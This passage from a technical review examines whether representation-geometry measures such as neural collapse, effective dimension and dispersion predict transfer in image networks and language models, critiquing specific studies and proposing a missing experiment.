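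The labels v1 and v2 mean something different for these networks. The paper's appendix names the weights, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* describes how each set was made. Both sets start from SWAG networks, which were pretrained to predict the hashtags of pictures. For v1, the developers froze the SWAG network and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. For v2, they fine-tuned the entire network on ImageNet.

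In v1, the layers that produce the representation never trained on ImageNet labels. ImageNet is not really in-distribution data for them, so a high dimension on ImageNet classes can't show that the network avoided specializing in its training classes. In v2, fine-tuning compressed the ImageNet classes, as expected, but the two larger networks mostly transferred better afterward. This goes against the idea that compression itself harms transfer, though fine-tuning also changed much else.

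PyTorch's v1 and v2 transformers also take images of different sizes, 224 pixels wide for v1 and 384, 512 or 518 for v2, depending on the network. Chou and colleagues report resizing all images to 224 pixels, but PyTorch's code rejects images of that size for the v2 weights, so they must have either used larger images or modified the networks. Larger images could have helped v2 on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as classifying aircraft, while running v2 at 224 pixels could have hurt it. Without knowing which they did, it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to fine-tuning.

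### When more dimension is worse

Untrained networks have very high effective dimension and transfer badly, so higher dimension doesn't always mean better transfer. These networks spread the images of a class in many directions, but few of those directions relate to what the images show.

In an earlier paper, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied how much a network's inner layers change during training. In what they call lazy learning, those layers barely change and most of the learning happens in the final classifier. The more the inner layers changed, the more separable the classes became. According to the GLUE formula, lower dimension is one way to increase separability. Some compression is therefore probably part of learning useful features, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that too much compression hurts transfer.

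A network's dimension alone doesn't show whether it is above or below the best value. Li and colleagues found the same problem with NC1 on the source classes, where looser clusters helped only up to a point that varied between experiments. Chou and colleagues address this by restricting their claim to trained networks with comparable in-distribution accuracy. That rules out random networks, but they don't say how close the accuracies must be. In the 14 ImageNet pairs in their table, the accuracies within each pair differed by 1 to 4 percentage points.

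Even in a well-trained network, high dimension may reflect useless variation, just as noise can raise RankMe. Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and low utility indicate reliance on a few shortcut features, such as grass in pictures of cows, though they acknowledge that this link needs a firmer theoretical basis. The markers measure the number of directions without identifying them, so they can't be used to distinguish a network that relies on shape from one that relies on background.

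### What a marker needs to show

Chou and colleagues compare their markers to cholesterol, which doctors used to assess the risk of heart disease before they understood the mechanism. Such a marker doesn't have to cause the outcome it predicts. If low dimension reliably accompanied poor transfer, it would be useful even if label smoothing caused both.

A marker that predicts transfer because both share a cause can fail when that cause changes. The newer recipe usually lowered dimension and harmed transfer in the convolutional networks, whereas fine-tuning lowered dimension and mostly improved transfer in the two larger transformers. Someone choosing between weights from unfamiliar recipes therefore can't know whether lower dimension will mean better or worse transfer. The CIFAR-10 experiments cover many learning rates and strengths of weight decay, but not changes such as pretraining on hashtags.

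Correlation alone also doesn't justify training networks to have higher-dimensional representations, which the paper suggests for future work. The closest existing test is the entropy penalty of Harun and colleagues, which raised the number of dimensions and improved transfer in a VGG17 but also loosened the clusters.

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, claims to show causation for a related measure, the participation ratio of all the representations together, computed without labels. Yadav also calls this "effective dimension". If each class has collapsed to a point, the dimension within each class is zero, but the participation ratio can still be high if the class centres spread out in many directions. Across 52 ImageNet networks, the participation ratio had a correlation of 0.50 with ImageNet accuracy, or 0.67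 after controlling for network size.

To test causation, Yadav added noise to networks and found that accuracy fell as the geometry deteriorated. Noise can cause errors directly by pushing examples across decision boundaries, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Yadav also measured accuracy on the existing task, not transfer to new classes.

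## Language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image networks, but a language model is also a classifier. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this by computing a final-layer representation of the context and comparing it with one weight vector per token. Each token can therefore be treated as a class whose examples are the contexts it follows.

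### Why next tokens can't fully collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears:

- There are at most as many classes as the representation has dimensions, plus one.
- All classes are equally common.
- The labels are unambiguous.
- Training continues well past zero error.

Language models meet none of these conditions. TinyStories, the collection of simple children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, contains 29,233 different tokens, while their widest model had 1,024 dimensions. The average token had about 16,000 examples, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Most language models also train for only a few passes through their data.

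The number of classes rules out the symmetric spacing of the class means (NC2) but not tight clustering, since 29,233 tight clusters could still fit in 1,024 dimensions. Ambiguity rules out complete NC1, because the same words can precede different tokens. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The model computes a single representation for these words, which counts as an example of the comma and of every other token that follows them. If all these classes shrank to points, they would shrink to the same point, and the model couldn't distinguish the tokens.

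Accurate prediction also requires some spread within a class. A model's next-token probabilities depend on the context only through the context's representation, so if "the" has a 90% chance of coming next in one context and a 30% chance in another, a good model must represent the two contexts differently, even when "the" follows both. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves a related result for groups of two tokens. The spread within a group must be at least proportional to how much the context reveals about which of the two tokens comes next.

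The argument from ambiguity is weaker for long contexts, because most of them occur only once in the training data. Each then has a single next token, which a large enough model could memorize. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages with this property. In one language, the eight labels combined two colours with four shapes, as in "red circle". Early in training, contexts that shared a colour or a shape had similar representations, although nothing in the labels rewarded this. By 10,000 epochs, this structure had weakened in the largest model, and the representations had moved towards the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse.

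Real language models stop far short of full collapse. Abrahao measured late-layer representations in 14 public models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was within classes, meaning among contexts followed by the same token. This corresponds to roughly 4 to 11 on the simpler version of NC1, which divides the variance within classes by the variance between them. The within-class share had no consistent relationship with model size, although one would expect it to be lower in larger models if it were just a result of unfinished collapse.

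### Collapse and validation loss

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models of 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, for up to ten passes through the data. Larger models and models trained for longer had tighter clusters, by the paper's measure, and lower loss on held-out stories.

That measure is a modified CDNV, which divides by two extra powers of the distance between centres to emphasize pairs of tokens that are hard to separate:

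(Var₁ + Var₂) / (2 ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖⁴)

Unlike the ordinary CDNV, the modified version depends on scale. For two classes with a variance of 4 and centres 10 units apart, it is 0.0004. Doubling every representation lowers it to 0.0001, while the ordinary CDNV stays at 0.04. Wu and Papyan report that the class means grew longer with model width and training, so part of the apparent tightening may be a change of scale. Abrahao describes this problem in an earlier version of his paper, where the same modification produced a false trend with model size spanning two orders of magnitude.

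Increasing model size could lower the loss and tighten the clusters without either causing the other. To hold size fixed, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model for a single epoch, changing only the order of the training data. The table shows the share of the variation in held-out loss that each property accounts for.

| Property | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness within classes (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
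| Equal angles between class means (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.0317 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of class means and classifier weights (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
| Agreement with the nearest-centre rule (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Wu and Papyan conclude that collapse is related to generalization even at a fixed scale, but the evidence for NC1 is weak. They tested seven properties, and NC1's p-value is above the threshold of about 0.007 that the usual correction for seven tests would require. The arrangement of the class means predicted generalization better than the tightness of the classes did. The held-out stories came from the same collection as the training stories, so the experiment doesn't test performance on other kinds of text.

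### Overall spread and spread within a class

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, seem to find the opposite, that wider spread goes with better prediction. They take one final-layer representation per text and define

dispersion = average of 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of texts

Dispersion is 0 if all the representations point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles on average. It differs from the dispersion score for corrupted images, which measures the distance between predicted classes.

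This dispersion ignores classes altogether. For a large number of representations scaled to length 1, it is almost exactly their total variance, which is the variance within classes plus the variance between them. Three made-up models show why the distinction matters:

| Model | Variance within classes | Variance between classes | Dispersion | Within ÷ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
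| B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5.00 |

B and C are both twice as dispersed as A, but B has tighter clusters than A and C has looser ones. A link between dispersion and good prediction is therefore not evidence for or against the clustering hypothesis.

Li and colleagues collected 500 groups of contexts from Wikipedia articles, each with 100 contexts followed by the same ten tokens, and tracked their representations while training a Llama model on the articles. As the training loss fell, the representations within each group moved apart, and so did the centres of the groups. Because both distances grew, the ratio between them, which CDNV measures, could have risen or fallen.

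Abrahao tracked broader groups of similar tokens through the training of the Pythia models. The share of variance between groups peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout, so the strength of this clustering was a poor indicator of model quality.

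### Dispersion and the difficulty of a text

For their main result, Li and colleagues compared texts while holding the model fixed. They sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. They then computed the dispersion of groups of passages with similar perplexity. Groups with lower perplexity were more dispersed in all ten models they tested, on Wikipedia articles, news and medical papers. In a Llama model, the relationship was stronger in later layers.

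Li and colleagues also tested whether dispersion indicates how many questions a model answers correctly. They drew samples of 100 questions from each question set, choosing the share that the model had answered correctly. The table gives the dispersion when all the answers were wrong and when all were right, for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They present the last three question sets as tests of distribution shift.

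| Question set | 1B, wrong → right | 3B, wrong → right | 8B, wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 0.043 → 0.058 | 0.092 → 0.153 | 0.080 → 0.140 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.040 → 0.061 | 0.090 → 0.144 | 0.079 → 0.118 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.030 → 0.035 | 0.051 → 0.071 | 0.051 → 0.075 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.708 → 0.729 | 0.716 → 0.727 | 0.693 → 0.711 |
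| QuAIL (reading comprehension) | 0.188 → 0.194 | 0.101 → 0.126 | 0.066 → 0.089 |

Dispersion was higher for correct answers in every case. The perplexity of the questions hardly changed, so dispersion seems to measure something that perplexity does not. One possible explanation is that a model's wrong answers are concentrated in a few subjects, such as mathematics, and questions on the same subject have similar representations. Dispersion would then partly reflect the mix of subjects.

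The relationship between dispersion and accuracy held on each new question set, but a curve fitted to one set can't be used on another. For the 8B model, a dispersion of 0.089 corresponds to 10% accuracy on MMLU and 100% on QuAIL. Li and colleagues estimated MMLU accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, but only after fitting a curve to labelled MMLU questions. They note that such a curve is specific to one model and one domain.

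Dispersion can't rank these models either. On QuAIL, the 1B model's wrong answers were more than twice as dispersed as the 8B model's right ones.

The paper's highest correlations with accuracy are 0.90 for mathematics and 0.95 for programming, both rank correlations across 30 checkpoints of one model. They are based on distances between the weight vectors of selected output tokens, such as digits, not on representations of text. Accuracy and these distances both rose during training, so the number of training steps might have predicted accuracy just as well.

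The paper also says this measure ranked nine Qwen models perfectly on mathematics, but its tables list eight, and the ranking is correct only among models of the same size. A 14B model with 93.9% accuracy scored 2.21, lower than the 2.59 scored by a 1.5B model with 49.8% accuracy.

### Training for more or less dispersion

Li and colleagues also changed dispersion directly while training a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text for 1,000 steps. At the best learning rate, rewarding dispersion lowered perplexity from 83.0 to 82.0, and penalizing it raised perplexity to 101.7. When they trained on Wikipedia and Python code together and rewarded only the distance between the representations of the two, perplexity fell from 166.9 to 155.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.1 to 20.5 on code.

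These experiments suggest that pulling all representations together harms prediction, at least early in training. They don't show that tightly clustering contexts with the same next token is harmful, because the penalty also pulls together contexts with different next tokens. Testing the clustering hypothesis would require penalizing the spread among contexts that share a next token. The models trained on both Wikipedia and code, so the improvement on the two together isn't evidence of out-of-distribution transfer.

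### Middle layers and the last layer

In some image networks, earlier layers transfer better than the last one. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found the same in language models in *Layer by Layer*. They tested representations from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying product reviews and grouping scientific papers by topic. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% across models, and the best layer was often near the middle.

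A likely reason is that the last layer specializes in predicting the next token, which these tasks don't require. Four image transformers that don't predict a sequence performed best at or near the last layer, while one that predicts image patches in order performed best in the middle, as the language models did. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than whether the data are text or images. But they tested the image networks on ImageNet, whose classes the supervised network had probably seen in training, so this comparison is weak evidence about new classes.

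They also compared several geometric measures with task performance across the layers of one Pythia model. Most correlated negatively with performance, including two that rise when representations spread over more directions. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that more spread went with lower perplexity. The findings are compatible because the Pythia analysis compared layers on new tasks, while Li and colleagues compared texts at the last layer. Depth could also explain the differences between layers, as with image networks.

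### Forecasting performance on unfamiliar text

Few studies have tested whether the geometry of a language model's representations of familiar text predicts how well it will do on unfamiliar text. Yadav reports that effective dimension also predicts the accuracy of 23 language models on standard text-classification datasets, but this result doesn't show whether it predicts accuracy on a different kind of text.

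Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small models, with 4 million to 75 million parameters, on the Pile, a large text collection. They varied the amount of text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate, then measured each model's loss on computer code from another collection. The Pile also contains some code, so the distribution shift was fairly mild.

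Loss on ordinary text predicted loss on code well, and the models fell close to a straight line. The table gives the rank correlation between loss on code and two properties of the final-layer representations. These are effective rank, which RankMe estimates, and average cosine similarity, which is 1 minus dispersion.

| Property | Raw correlation | After controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|
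| Effective rank | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.13 | −0.03 |

The high raw correlation for effective rank is mostly due to model size and the amount of training text, and it drops to 0.002 after a linear adjustment for both. Neither property improved predictions of the loss once size, computing power and amount of text were known. When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematical web pages, the less dispersed models had slightly lower loss after the same kind of control, contrary to what Li and colleagues would predict.

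These results are evidence against dispersion as a marker, at least in small models. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test clustering, because they didn't measure the spread among representations of contexts that share a next token.

The missing experiment would take many models with similar loss on familiar text and measure that spread on the same text, using a ratio that doesn't depend on scale. It would then test the models on several unfamiliar kinds of text and check whether the ratio improves on a forecast from ordinary loss and the training settings. It could also test behaviour, such as whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English still refuses them in other languages. The 108 models of Kulkarni and colleagues would be a good starting point for the loss comparison, since they vary in their training settings and have known losses on both familiar and unfamiliar text.
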